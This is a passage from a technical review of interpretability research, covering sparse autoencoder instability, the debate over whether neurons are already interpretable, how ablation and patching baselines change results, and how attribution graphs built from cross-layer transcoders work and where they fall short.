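where $\hat{x}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ units, $S_m$ is their sparsity penalty and $\beta_m$ is how much that level counts. The standard design sets every $\beta_m$ to 1. A hole for New York would then hurt the small inner SAE, which has no New York unit to fill it. But the inner levels are very narrow SAEs, so they hedge more.

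Chanin and colleagues found that the two faults push a unit in opposite directions and can partly cancel. When they weighted each inner level 0.75 times as much as the next one out, the SAE beat both the standard and the Matryoshka designs on several but not all benchmark measures. They say both problems remain. Matryoshka SAEs also missed most of the true features in Korznikov and colleagues' artificial data, so fixing the holes doesn't ensure that the features are right.

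### Another seed, another set of features

SAE training starts from random numbers set by a seed. If the features belong to the model, SAEs trained with different seeds should learn the same ones. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this by training SAEs with about 131,000 units each on one of Llama 3 8B's feedforward networks, the part of a layer that processes each token separately. Only 30 percent of the features were shared across seeds.

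Paulo and Belrose saw the same problem in three language models, at several layers and with two datasets. SAEs that use the older sparsity penalty on unit strengths were more stable than TopK SAEs, even at equal sparsity. But TopK SAEs came closest to the true features in Korznikov and colleagues' artificial data, so stability may be a poor guide to which design to trust. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating an SAE's features as a useful way to divide up the activations, not as a full list of what the model uses.

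In one respect, the 30 percent figure makes the problem look worse than it is. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, estimated for each feature how likely a similar one was to reappear with another seed. The stable features carried most of the information that mattered for reconstruction and for the model's predictions, while the unstable ones had little effect and mostly responded to rare words or spellings. In an artificial example, a group of features also occupied the same small region of activation space across runs, but the runs divided that region differently, much as two correct maps of the same field can use different axes.

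A researcher who reports that a model has a feature for some idea could train a second SAE with a different random seed and check whether the feature reappears. But this only rules out features that are accidents of the seed. Absorption lowers the loss in every run, so both SAEs can have the same gap in a feature, just as guided backpropagation produces the same picture every time.

### Do networks need untangling?

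All these faults come from the second network that researchers train to interpret the first. Researchers accepted them because single neurons seemed unreadable. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argues that researchers misread the early evidence for superposition. Cammarata helped produce some of that evidence while working with Chris Olah on the circuits research that introduced the idea.

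The best-known examples of neurons that mix unrelated things came from InceptionV1, an image classifier in which one neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer could be interpreted. Cammarata blames flaws in the architecture and weak interpretability tools. When he trained versions with newer architectural improvements, keeping the model's size and training data the same, 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The small ones had coarser neurons, such as one for cars in general where a large model had several for different kinds of car, but they did not mix unrelated things.

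Cammarata is more tentative about language models and calls the essay a working hypothesis. From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90 percent of "neuron poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) have one main function. OpenAI's 2023 project, which he started, had found about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. He says most neurons that seem to mix functions developed step by step during training. One responded to "iy", then to "diy", and finally to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

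The retrained classifiers are the stronger evidence, because size and data stayed fixed while the neurons changed. The 90 percent figure depends on what counts as one job for a neuron, as Cammarata acknowledges. A person can connect almost any two uses of a neuron with a story like the one about "iy", much as annotators in the BERT study found patterns in random directions.

The companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small subnetworks (experts). Ablating the weakest 92.2 percent of the expert neurons' activations raised the model's loss by only 2.9 percent. Given a written description of a neuron, a judge predicted with 95 percent accuracy whether it would be active in a passage. But the comparison was with random text, so descriptions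 that are too broad could still pass. Tigges and colleagues also concede that some neurons really do have several unrelated roles.

Other groups had reached similar conclusions by different methods. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, reported months earlier that neurons are as sparse a basis for tracing circuits as SAE features. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what each neuron adds to the output as well as what activates it. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active for two seemingly unrelated subjects, a password-cracking tool and a Gospel, but it adds "John" in both cases, for John the Ripper and for the evangelist. Neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the sampled cases. In a second part, they found that neurons usually detected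 harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples but steered models about as well as trained methods.

Critics have asked whether the result holds for larger models. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a group writing as inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to stay within the same 2.9 percent rise in loss. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000 because larger models have many more neurons. A circuit with that many parts is hard to follow even if each part is readable. The group also notes that Goodfire's published figure leaves out the subnetwork that processes every token. That figure implies that the model keeps 7.8 percent of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule, but the share is about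 18 percent when the subnetwork is included.

SAEs may still be useful even if the neurons are clean. *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* (Linsefors, 2026) argues that compression like superposition happens in the residual stream, which has to carry far more information than it has room for, but not in the neurons. Many SAEs, including those in the absorption study, work on the residual stream. An earlier forum post, *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, points out that neurons can respond to several features even when there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own. For example, if a network stores two features in two neurons as (1, 1) and (1, −1), each neuron responds to both features.

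A neuron is at least part of the model, so retraining the interpretability method can't create gaps in it, but its description still has to hold on text unlike the examples used to produce it. The blogger testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, asked which prompts Goodfire had used and suggested repeating the tests on gibberish, jailbreaks and patterns that a model has to learn within the prompt. Models are most likely to surprise their developers on such inputs.

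## Does activation patching repeat the problem of choosing a baseline?

A good description of a neuron or an SAE feature covers when the unit is active, but not what the model does with it. To find that out, researchers change the unit's value and see how the output changes. They can't remove a value without replacing it, because the later layers still require an input. Saliency map researchers had the same problem when they needed an image to represent "nothing there".

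### The blank image in integrated gradients

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced integrated gradients to fix a fault in the plain gradient. Its example is a network with one input, $F(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$. The output rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so a gradient map gives the input no credit, even though lowering $x$ to 0 would lower the output to 0.

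Integrated gradients adds up the gradients on the straight line from a baseline $x'$ to the input $x$:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

For $x = 2$ and a baseline of 0, the slope is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second. The integral is 0.5, so the attribution is 2 × 0.5 = 1.

The attributions of all the inputs add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, a property called completeness, so the total attribution depends on the baseline. With a baseline of 1.5, the same input to the same network gets an attribution of 0, because the network outputs 1 at both the baseline and the input.

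Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that the network scores near zero and that contains no signal, such as a black image or, for text, a vector of zeros. They accept that random noise also represents absence, but add that a black image may give cleaner pictures of edges. Cleaner edges make a map look more plausible, but they don't show that it is more faithful to the network.

Pixels that match the baseline get zero importance, so a black baseline gives no credit to the black parts of a killer whale, an example from *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020). The article also imagines a medical model that takes a patient's blood sugar as an input. With a baseline of zero, a blood sugar of zero gets no importance, although it would be fatal. Using a blurred copy of the image as the baseline instead favours fine detail, and random noise will match some pixels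 by chance. Averaging over many random baselines reduces the chance matches but requires choosing a distribution to draw them from.

The choice of baseline also affects the deletion test for saliency maps, in which researchers replace the highest-ranked pixels and measure how far the network's score falls. Binder and colleagues, for example, replaced them with blurred patches. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) ran this test on more than 15 attribution methods, and the ranking of the methods depended on what replaced the pixels. They proved that this happens even with a linear model, whose workings are known.

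Suppose a linear model multiplies the brightness of two pixels, 0.2 and 0.9, by 3 and 1 and adds the results. Setting the first or second pixel to zero lowers the score by 0.6 or 0.9 respectively, so the second pixel matters more. Adding random noise that averages 0.5 to the first or second pixel shifts the score by 1.5 or 0.5 on average, so the first pixel matters more. The best ranking comes from gradient × input for the zero baseline and from the plain gradient for the noise.

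### Five replacements for an activation

Researchers who ablate parts of a language model usually choose among five replacements.

| Ablation | What the researcher puts in | Question it helps answer |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | Zeros | What does the model lose without any output from this component, including output that never changes? |
| Mean | The component's average over a reference set | How much does it matter that the component responds to this particular input? |
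| Resample | The component's value on another input, either random or chosen to differ in one respect | What changes if this component processes the other input instead? |
| Noise | Random noise, usually added to the vectors of key tokens before restoring components one at a time | Which components can bring back the answer after the input is scrambled? |
| Optimal | The constant that does the least damage over a set of inputs | How well could the model do with no information from this component about the current input? |

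Zero ablation is the simplest choice, but zero has no special meaning for most components. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses zero ablation but notes that there is no reason to think zero is neutral, so it repeats its main experiments with mean ablation.

A small example shows how much the answers can differ. Suppose a unit has the value 5 on some prompt and the output is max(0, value − 3), which is 2 here. On four reference prompts, the unit's values are 5, 5, 5 and 1.

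| Method | Value put in | New output | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Mean ablation | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Resample ablation, averaged over the four values | 5, 5, 5 or 1 | 1.5 on average | 0.5 |
| Optimal ablation | 4.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Gradient × value | None | None | 5 |

Zero ablation shows that the output depends entirely on this unit. Resampling has a small effect because the unit is usually at 5, so three times out of four the researcher puts the same number back. Gradient × value gives 5, more than the whole output, because it extends the slope at 5 down to zero even though the output is flat below 3. Noise can reverse the sign of the measured effect. If it adds or subtracts 3 with equal chance, the output is 5 or 0, which averages 2.5, so ablating the unit this way raises the output on average.

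The optimal replacement value depends on how we measure damage. The correct outputs on the reference prompts are 2, 2, 2 and 0. With squared error, the best constant output is their average, 1.5, which requires a replacement value of 4.5. With absolute error, the best constant output is 2, which requires a value of 5, and the unit then seems to have no effect.

For this unit, integrated gradients gives 2 with a baseline of 0, the same as zero ablation, and 1 with a baseline of 4, the same as mean ablation. When only one value changes, choosing a baseline for integrated gradients is the same as choosing an ablation value.

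### Noise or another prompt?

In 2022 Kevin Meng and others tried to find where GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI language model, stores facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower. They added noise to the vectors for the subject's name and then restored the original activations a few layers at a time. Restoring the feedforward steps in the early-middle layers did the most to recover the correct answer.

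Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, repeated this with 145 pairs of prompts, replacing the noise with a change of subject, such as from the Eiffel Tower to the Colosseum. The effect peaked clearly around layer 16 with noise, but the peak hardly stood out with a changed subject. The noise peak was two to five times as high, depending on how many layers they restored together. On some arithmetic tasks in another model, however, changing the tokens gave the sharper picture.

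Zhang and Nanda also tested one of the most studied circuits in language models. Given "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", GPT-2 small predicts "Mary". Kevin Wang and others had traced this task, called indirect object identification, to a set of attention heads. Both kinds of corruption led Zhang and Nanda to heads in this circuit, but not to the same ones. With noise, one early head seemed to hurt performance on some measures, although it normally helps by detecting that a name is repeated.

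Part of the gap may come from noise disrupting the heads' usual behaviour. On ordinary prompts, the heads that copy the answer put 0.58 of their attention on the correct name. With noise, they put 0.26 on one name and 0.21 on the other. When the researchers restored the heads that steer this attention, the model's preference for the correct name recovered to 1.04 after a token change, where 1 is complete recovery, but only to 0.49 after noise. They recommend changing tokens where possible, because the altered prompt is still ordinary text.

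The results also depend on the measure. Probability can miss heads that lower the model's score for the correct name, because if that name's probability is already near zero on the corrupted prompt, patching those heads can't lower it much further. Zhang and Nanda therefore prefer the logit difference, the model's raw score for the correct name minus its raw score for the wrong one.

### One circuit, many scores

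Researchers test a circuit by ablating everything outside it and seeing how much of the model's performance remains. Arora and colleagues, who trace circuits among neurons, use a common form of the score:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $m(M)$ is the full model's performance, $m(C)$ is the performance with only the circuit intact, and $m(\varnothing)$ is the performance with everything ablated. The ablation value affects both $m(C)$ and $m(\varnothing)$. Suppose the full model scores 4 and the circuit alone scores 3. If the fully ablated model scores 1, faithfulness is 2/3, or about 0.67. If a different ablation value lowers the fully ablated score to −1 and leaves the circuit at 3, faithfulness is 4/5, or 0.8.

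*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) compared seven earlier circuit and patching studies and found that no two used the same procedure. Kevin Wang and his co-authors had originally reported that the indirect object circuit recovered 87 percent of the model's logit difference, which they measured by mean-ablating whole components, only at the token positions that the circuit didn't cover. When Miller and colleagues ablated the connections between components instead, the median score rose well above 100 percent, so the circuit alone preferred the right name more strongly than the full model did. This is the most worrying result, because the original claim was about connections. Resampling instead of using the mean lowered the scores, as did ablating at every token position, and some combinations gave scores below zero.

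A circuit's score even depends on whether we average before or after dividing. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. If we average first, the circuit recovers 2.5/2.5, or 100 percent. If we calculate a percentage for each prompt and average those, we get (75 + 200)/2, or 137.5 percent. Miller and colleagues found the same kind of gap in the real circuit, where a few prompts had scores in the tens of thousands of percent.

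Their clearest case is a toy transformer compiled from a known program, so the correct circuit should be beyond dispute. At each position, the program outputs the share of characters so far that are an "x". One connection carries only the positions of the characters, which are the same for every input. Resampling from another input leaves this information unchanged, so the connection is excluded from the circuit, but zero ablation removes the information, so the connection is included. An earlier study had treated the zero-ablation circuit as the correct one, and three automatic search methods that used resampling failed to recover it. When Miller and colleagues used the resampling circuit as the correct one instead, all three methods recovered it perfectly.

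They conclude that a set of prompts alone can't define an ideal circuit. Researchers should use zero ablation if they want the indirect object circuit to include whatever makes the model output a name at all, and mean ablation if they take that for granted and want to know how the model picks the right name.

### Choosing the least damaging value

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, argue that ablation causes two kinds of damage. Deletion removes information that the model needs. Spoofing adds false information, for example by inserting a value that normally means the prompt is about someone else. Only deletion shows how important a component is. Their solution is to find, by training, the constant that keeps the ablated model's predictions closest to the original ones:

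$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_x\, \mathcal{L}\big(M(x;\, a),\, M(x)\big)$$

where $M(x; a)$ is the model's output on input $x$ with the component fixed at $a$. A constant contains no information about the current input, so any extra damage from zeros, means or random resampling must come from spoofing.

On the indirect object task, optimal ablation of a typical component did only 11 percent as much damage as zero ablation, 18 percent as much as resampling and 33 percent as much as mean ablation. Optimal ablation by definition can't do more damage than the others, but the size of the gap suggests that most of the damage from the usual ablations on this task comes from the disturbance that the replacement causes.

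The choice of baseline also changed which parts of the model seemed to matter. When Li and Janson repeated the search for stored facts in GPT-2 XL with a trained constant instead of noise, restoring attention layers 30 to 34 at the last token recovered 42.6 percent of the lost probability. With noise, no group of five attention layers recovered more than 20.2 percent. For groups centred on layers 15 to 23, the average recovery fell from 7.0 percent with noise to 1.7 percent with the constant.

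"Optimal Ablation for Interpretability" replaces a component's output with the constant that minimizes the model's expected loss, and argues that this measure is better partly because circuits found by hand do well under it. On the indirect object task, an automatic search for circuits of the same size could reduce the damage by only 29 percent relative to the hand-found circuit, compared with 84 to 85 percent under other ablations. But this argument assumes that the hand-found circuits are right. The constant also depends on the set of inputs used to fit it. If every prompt in the set calls for a name, the constant can encode that the answer is a name, and ablation would then fail to show how the model knows this. Optimal ablation therefore removes the need to choose a value, but researchers still have to choose a set of inputs.

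Some findings hold up across replacement values, and the experiment's design can matter much more than the value chosen. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) looked for the backup heads in GPT-2 small, which take over when other heads fail. Ranking heads by ablating them one at a time gave an AUROC between 0.60 with zeros and 0.75 with the mean. The paper's own ranking, which ablates heads in combination, scored between 0.94 and 0.97 with all four replacements tested.

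### A null model for ablation

Even if a researcher tries several replacements, they may all share the same fault. If part of a network is fragile, any disturbance there may lower accuracy, whatever information the researcher has removed. Kousar and Zia (2026) built a null model to test for this in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*.

Mean ablation of a block, one of the network's stacked units, changes the residual stream by the block's average output minus its actual output. If that difference is (3, −1, 0), the null adds the same numbers in a shuffled order, such as (0, 3, −1). The shuffled disturbance has the same size and enters at the same place, but is unrelated to what the block computed. If the real ablation does no more damage than the shuffled one, the damage is weak evidence about the block's function.

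They ran the test on all 50,000 validation images of ImageNet. In the smallest version of MambaVision, an image classifier that combines attention with another kind of layer, mean-ablating one block lowered accuracy by 0.34 percentage points on average. The shuffled version lowered it by nearly the same amount, 0.016 points more on average, with a 90 percent interval from 0.016 points less to 0.044 points more.

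The test can detect a difference when there is one. In DeiT-Small, an ordinary vision transformer, the real ablation of one layer did 4.2 points more damage than the null. In the first layer, the null did 10.1 points of damage and the real ablation only 1.4, so shuffling can itself do a lot of damage. Kousar and Zia checked this with a second null that keeps each number in place but flips some of the signs, and they got the same result for MambaVision.

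The finding is more modest than it first appears because MambaVision barely depends on any single block. The share of the total damage specific to a block's content was 0.20 in the smallest MambaVision, 0.24 in Swin-T (another transformer classifier) and 0.91 in DeiT-Small. Removing many blocks at once gave a clearer result. The smallest MambaVision lost 20.6 points without any of its attention blocks, compared with 7.8 for a null that also kept the disturbances aligned across blocks.

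Resample ablation wouldn't have revealed the problem. It ranked the MambaVision blocks in almost the same order as mean ablation (rank correlation 0.96) because both mostly reflected which places in the network are fragile. Agreement between baselines is therefore weaker evidence than it seems. Kousar and Zia tested only image classifiers, so their results don't show how much of a language model's circuit would pass the same test.

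### Gradients come back

Patching every connection separately is slow. GPT-2 small has 32,491 connections between its components, and each test requires another run of the model. Attribution patching estimates all the effects from a few runs. If $z$ is an activation, $z'$ is its replacement and $L$ is the loss, the estimated change is

$$\Delta L \approx (z' - z)^\top\, \nabla L$$

where $\nabla L$ is the gradient of the loss at the point where the activation arrives. When researchers apply it to connections, they call it edge attribution patching, or EAP. It needs only two forward passes and one backward pass.

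Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, point out that this formula is essentially gradient × input with a baseline, applied inside the model. It has the same fault. In the toy example, replacing 5 with 1 lowers the output by 2, but the slope at 5 is 1, so the estimate is a drop of 4. Replacing 1 with 5 raises the output by 2, but the slope at 1 is zero, so the estimate is no change.

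Their solution, EAP-IG, is the one Sundararajan and colleagues used in 2017. It averages the gradient over several steps between the altered prompt and the original:

$$\text{score} = (z'_u - z_u)^\top\, \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial L\big(s' + \tfrac{k}{m}(s - s')\big)}{\partial z_v}$$

Here $s$ and $s'$ are the token vectors of the original and altered prompts, $z_u$ and $z'_u$ are the sending component's outputs on them, and $z_v$ is the receiving component's input. Hanna and colleagues use five steps. In the toy example, the five steps from 1 to 5 are at 1.8, 2.6, 3.4, 4.2 and 5. The slope is 1 at three of these points, so the estimate is −4 × 0.6 = −2.4, much closer to the true value of −2.

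They compared the methods on six tasks in GPT-2 small, scoring each circuit by how much of the model's performance it preserved. On subject-verb agreement, circuits from plain EAP preserved nothing until they had 1,000 connections, partly because it missed an essential connection from the input to the first feedforward step. On naming a capital's country, EAP-IG's circuits scored at least 0.2 higher than EAP's at every size. But on the indirect object task, both methods levelled off near 0.6, while circuits from real patching quickly passed 0.8.

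Relevance patching keeps the attribution patching formula but replaces the gradient with coefficients from layer-wise relevance propagation, another method from the saliency period. Layer-wise relevance propagation starts with the network's output score and works backwards to the original input, using fixed rules to divide the score among each layer's inputs.

Sundararajan and colleagues criticised layer-wise relevance propagation because it can give different attributions for two networks that always produce the same outputs. This matters for a saliency map, which is supposed to explain the network's overall behaviour, but much less inside a model, where researchers want to tell apart two ways of computing the same thing. But the researcher still has to choose the propagation rules as well as the baseline. Guided backpropagation also changed the rule for the backward pass, and its crisp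 pictures came from that change.

Estimates of patching effects have an advantage over heatmaps because researchers can check them by running the patch. Hanna and colleagues did this and found that EAP-IG's scores correlated above 0.8 with the real effects on every task. This confirms that the method approximates patching well, but it doesn't help with the choice of $z'$, because the estimate and the real patch use the same replacement.

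### Does the contrast define the question?

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) think researchers should use this choice deliberately (*How to use and interpret activation patching*). No prompt is neutral, but researchers don't need a neutral prompt to study one difference. When a model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome", its activations hold many facts, including the prompt's language and that it's about a landmark. Patching from "The Louvre is in" locates the parts that handle the landmark. Patching from an Italian version of the prompt locates where the model keeps track of the language, and changing "in the city of" to "in the country of" locates the parts that decide which fact to look up.

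This answers part of the criticism. If one researcher patches from the Louvre prompt and another from the Italian prompt, they will find different components, and both can be right. The disagreement over the compiled toy transformer also disappears once someone decides whether tracking positions is part of the task.

People could defend saliency maps the same way. Integrated gradients with a black baseline correctly divides the difference between the network's score for a photo and its score for a black image among the pixels. Readers mistakenly took the map to show what the network relied on in general. A paper that patches between two names and then reports "the heads that handle names" makes the same mistake. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that patching doesn't support claims about prompts outside the set tested.

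Researchers can also easily misjudge what a contrast covers. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) studied a small model on a coding task in which the two prompts of each pair used the same variable name. Patching between them could never reveal the part of the circuit that copies the name, because the name didn't change. The paper found that patching easily gave good scores but produced unsatisfying circuits, while mean ablation over the whole set of prompts gave more complete ones. Zhang and Nanda saw a similar effect in the indirect object task. Changing the second mention of the subject missed most of the three heads that copy the answer, while changing the other two names revealed all of them with almost every method.

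Even with a fixed pair of prompts, the direction of patching matters, as Heimersheim and Nanda explain. Suppose an output needs both component A and component B. If a researcher copies the original value of A into a run on the altered prompt, the output stays wrong because B is still wrong. If they copy the altered value of A into a run on the original prompt, the output breaks. Only the second experiment shows that A matters. If either component is enough by itself, only the first does. A full description of an experiment therefore needs the direction of patching as well as the pair of prompts.

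Other choices don't correspond to any question a researcher would ask. A researcher studying how a model picks a name isn't asking whether to average before or after dividing, but Miller and colleagues found that this choice changed the score substantially. Some behaviours have no obvious contrast. It's easy to swap "Eiffel Tower" for "Colosseum", but much harder to write a matching prompt that differs only in whether the model should be tactful. Li and Janson make this point about general behaviours, and add that a well-matched prompt can reveal some of the information it's meant to remove.

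So stating the contrast reveals the baseline problem but doesn't remove it. One response is to report how the result changes with the baseline. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) measures the effect of the same sets of attention heads by removing them and by patching in both directions. It also reruns its whole search for important heads on data with swapped labels, to see whether the search would find an equally strong effect by chance. According to the paper, passing this test doesn't show that the chosen heads are the only ones that could produce the effect, or the smallest such set.

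## What do attribution graphs inherit from linear attribution?

Attribution patching gives wrong estimates where the model is nonlinear. Researchers building attribution graphs avoid this by replacing or freezing the model's nonlinear parts, so that the influence of one feature on another is a simple multiplication. The gradient then gives an exact answer for the altered model, but researchers want to understand the original.

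### Building a graph for one prompt

Ameisen and colleagues start with the feedforward steps, because much of a feature's influence on later layers passes through the neurons there and is hard to follow. They train a cross-layer transcoder to imitate all of the model's feedforward steps together. Each transcoder feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the feedforward output of that layer and every later one:

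$$a^{\ell} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\,x^{\ell}\big), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

Here $x^{\ell}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, $a^{\ell}$ holds the strengths of that layer's features, and $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ is the approximation of that layer's feedforward output. JumpReLU sets values below a learned threshold to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. As with an SAE, training penalises both reconstruction error and active features. The largest transcoder for an 18-layer research model had 10 million features, with about 88 active per token and a reconstruction error of about 11.5 percent. The largest for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, with 235 active per token and an error of 21.7 percent.

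Replacing the feedforward steps with the transcoder gives a replacement model. For the 18-layer model, the replacement picked the same next token as the original about 50 percent of the time. Ameisen and colleagues measured this on prompts where the original predicted the correct token with less than 80 percent confidence, so easy continuations don't inflate the figure.

A replacement model that differs from the original half the time can't explain a particular answer, so attribution graphs use a local replacement model built for each prompt. This model adds an error node at every layer and token to correct whatever the transcoder got wrong there. It also freezes the attention patterns and normalisation denominators at the values the original model computed on that prompt. Its activations and outputs then match the original's exactly.

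The graph has nodes for the tokens, the active features, the errors and the likely outputs. The edge from a source feature $s$ to a target $t$ is

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\, w_{s\to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the strength of the source. The virtual weight $w_{s\to t}$ adds up all the linear routes from what the source writes to what the target reads, including routes through the frozen attention heads.

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. To prune it, Ameisen and colleagues ignore the signs of the edges, rescale each node's incoming edges to add up to 1, and calculate how much each node influences the output over all paths. They keep the nodes responsible for about 80 percent of that influence. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one edge in 500.

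In the last step, researchers group related features by hand. For example, given "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", the model continues with "DAG". Three separate features are active on "Digital", each for a different spelling or context, but only the initial "D" matters here, so the researchers merge them into one box, called a supernode. They tried automatic grouping, but no method could produce all the groupings they needed. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes a way to reduce this labour. Supernodes compensate for feature splitting, but their labels can be as wrong as any other feature label.

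### What the edges add up to

The edges into a feature add up exactly to its input, which JumpReLU compares with the threshold. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) explains that freezing the nonlinear parts makes the model locally linear around one prompt. The virtual weight is the derivative of the target's input with respect to the source's strength, so an edge is gradient × input with a zero baseline. The slope between two directly connected features is constant in the local replacement model, so the formula is correct.

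Suppose a target feature with a threshold of zero receives an edge of 6 from one source and −2 from another. Its input is 4, so its strength is 4. If we remove the first source, the input falls by 6, to −2, but the strength falls by only 4, because a feature's strength can't go below zero. If we halve the first source instead, the input is 3 − 2 = 1, and the strength falls by 3, as the edge predicts. The edges give the exact change in the target's input, but they give the exact change in its strength only as long as the target stays active.

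Attribution graphs omit features that are off. If a feature receives edges of 2 and −5, its input is −3 and it doesn't appear in the graph, although removing the second source would turn it on. By comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about the fictional "Michael Batkin", Ameisen and colleagues found "can't answer" features in Haiku that other features suppress when the model recognises a name. To explain why the model invents a fact, a researcher has to find out why these features are off, but the graph doesn't show them.

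The exact match between the local model and the original isn't evidence that the graph is accurate. The error nodes add back whatever the transcoder misses, so a transcoder with no active features would match the original just as well. Every path in its graph would start at an error node or skip the feedforward layers.

### How much of the graph is error?

Ameisen and colleagues use two scores to measure how much of a graph runs through features. The replacement score is the share of influence from the prompt's tokens to the output that passes through no error nodes. The completeness score is the share of each node's input that comes from something other than errors, averaged over nodes according to their influence on the output. (It has nothing to do with the completeness property of integrated gradients.)

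For one example prompt, the graph from the 10-million-feature transcoder had a replacement score of 0.61 and a completeness score of 0.80. With per-layer transcoders, whose features write only to their own layer, the scores were 0.37 and 0.78. Better training has since improved results on other models. *Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang et al., 2026) sets one limit on the number of active features across all layers, and how that limit is divided among the layers is learned during training. On Qwen3-8B, this method averaged 0.617 for replacement and 0.902 for completeness over 100 prompts, while the other cross-layer designs tested had replacement scores of 0.577 to 0.589.

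The replacement and completeness scores can differ a lot because errors compound along a path. If every node gets 80 percent of its input from features, 64 percent of the influence along a two-link path is free of errors, compared with 41 percent along a four-link path. The completeness score is 0.8 in both cases. On an analogy prompt, Ameisen and colleagues found an average path length of 2.3 with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with per-layer ones. A transcoder can therefore raise its replacement score by shortening paths, even if it explains no single step better.

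Both scores measure how influence divides between features and errors within the local replacement model. They don't compare the graph's mechanism with the original model's, and they don't apply to the simplified diagrams that most readers see. Ameisen and colleagues say they chose not to measure whether those diagrams are sufficient to produce the behaviour, because the diagrams leave out "boring" but necessary parts such as features for "this is a math problem".

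Error nodes can dominate the graph on unusual prompts. When Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a request for malware written in scrambled capitals and misspellings, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, and the researchers couldn't trace where the refusal came from. This is a serious gap for safety work, because attackers use prompts like this.

### Checking the edges against the original model

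To test whether the graph describes the original model, Ameisen and colleagues ablated each feature on 20 prompts and measured how much the features downstream of it changed. The rank correlation between the influence the graph predicted and the measured effect was 0.72. The graph is therefore informative about which features affect which, but they ignored whether an effect was positive or negative and kept the attention patterns frozen.

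In a broader test, Ameisen and colleagues perturbed the local replacement model and the original model in the same way and compared the resulting changes. One layer later, the two models' changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The differences grew from layer to layer. The directions of the changes stayed roughly right, but their sizes could be badly wrong, and larger transcoders did worse. The researchers suspect the frozen normalisation is the cause, because the original model rescales a perturbation and the local replacement model doesn't.

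Their case studies look more successful than this, partly because some of the checks are easy to pass. Suppose a graph shows that feature A excites B, B excites C, and C raises the probability of a word. If a researcher suppresses A, B will almost certainly fall, because the experiment uses the same fixed weights and frozen attention that produced the edge. Ameisen and colleagues say that such direct edges are "nearly forced to be confirmed". Checking whether C and the word's probability also fall is a more meaningful test.

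Researchers also choose the strength and location of an intervention. For the "DAG" prompt, *Circuit Tracing* reversed the sign of each feature group's activation and used the range of layers that suppressed the output most. Suppressing the group that promotes an "A" in the second position had little effect at this strength, so the paper used −5 times the group's normal activation. It suggests that ordinary ablation is too weak because the features capture only part of each mechanism. That may be true, but a change in output is weaker evidence for the graph if a researcher can keep increasing the strength until the change appears.

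The addition case study is more convincing. To add 36 and 59, Haiku uses one set of features for the last digit of the sum and another for its approximate size. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for the 6 in 36, the model confidently answered 98 instead of 95. The 8 is the last digit of 9 + 9, and the tens digit is unchanged, so the two paths seem to be separate. But when they suppressed the features for the 9 in 59, the model answered 91, although 6 + 6 would give a last digit of 2.

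### What frozen attention hides

Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", and it continued with "Sally". The graph shows strong edges from the earlier "Sally" to the output "Sally". The model picked that word using induction heads, which attend to what came after the previous "Aunt". The graph has no edge for this selection, because the freezing step had already fixed where each head attends.

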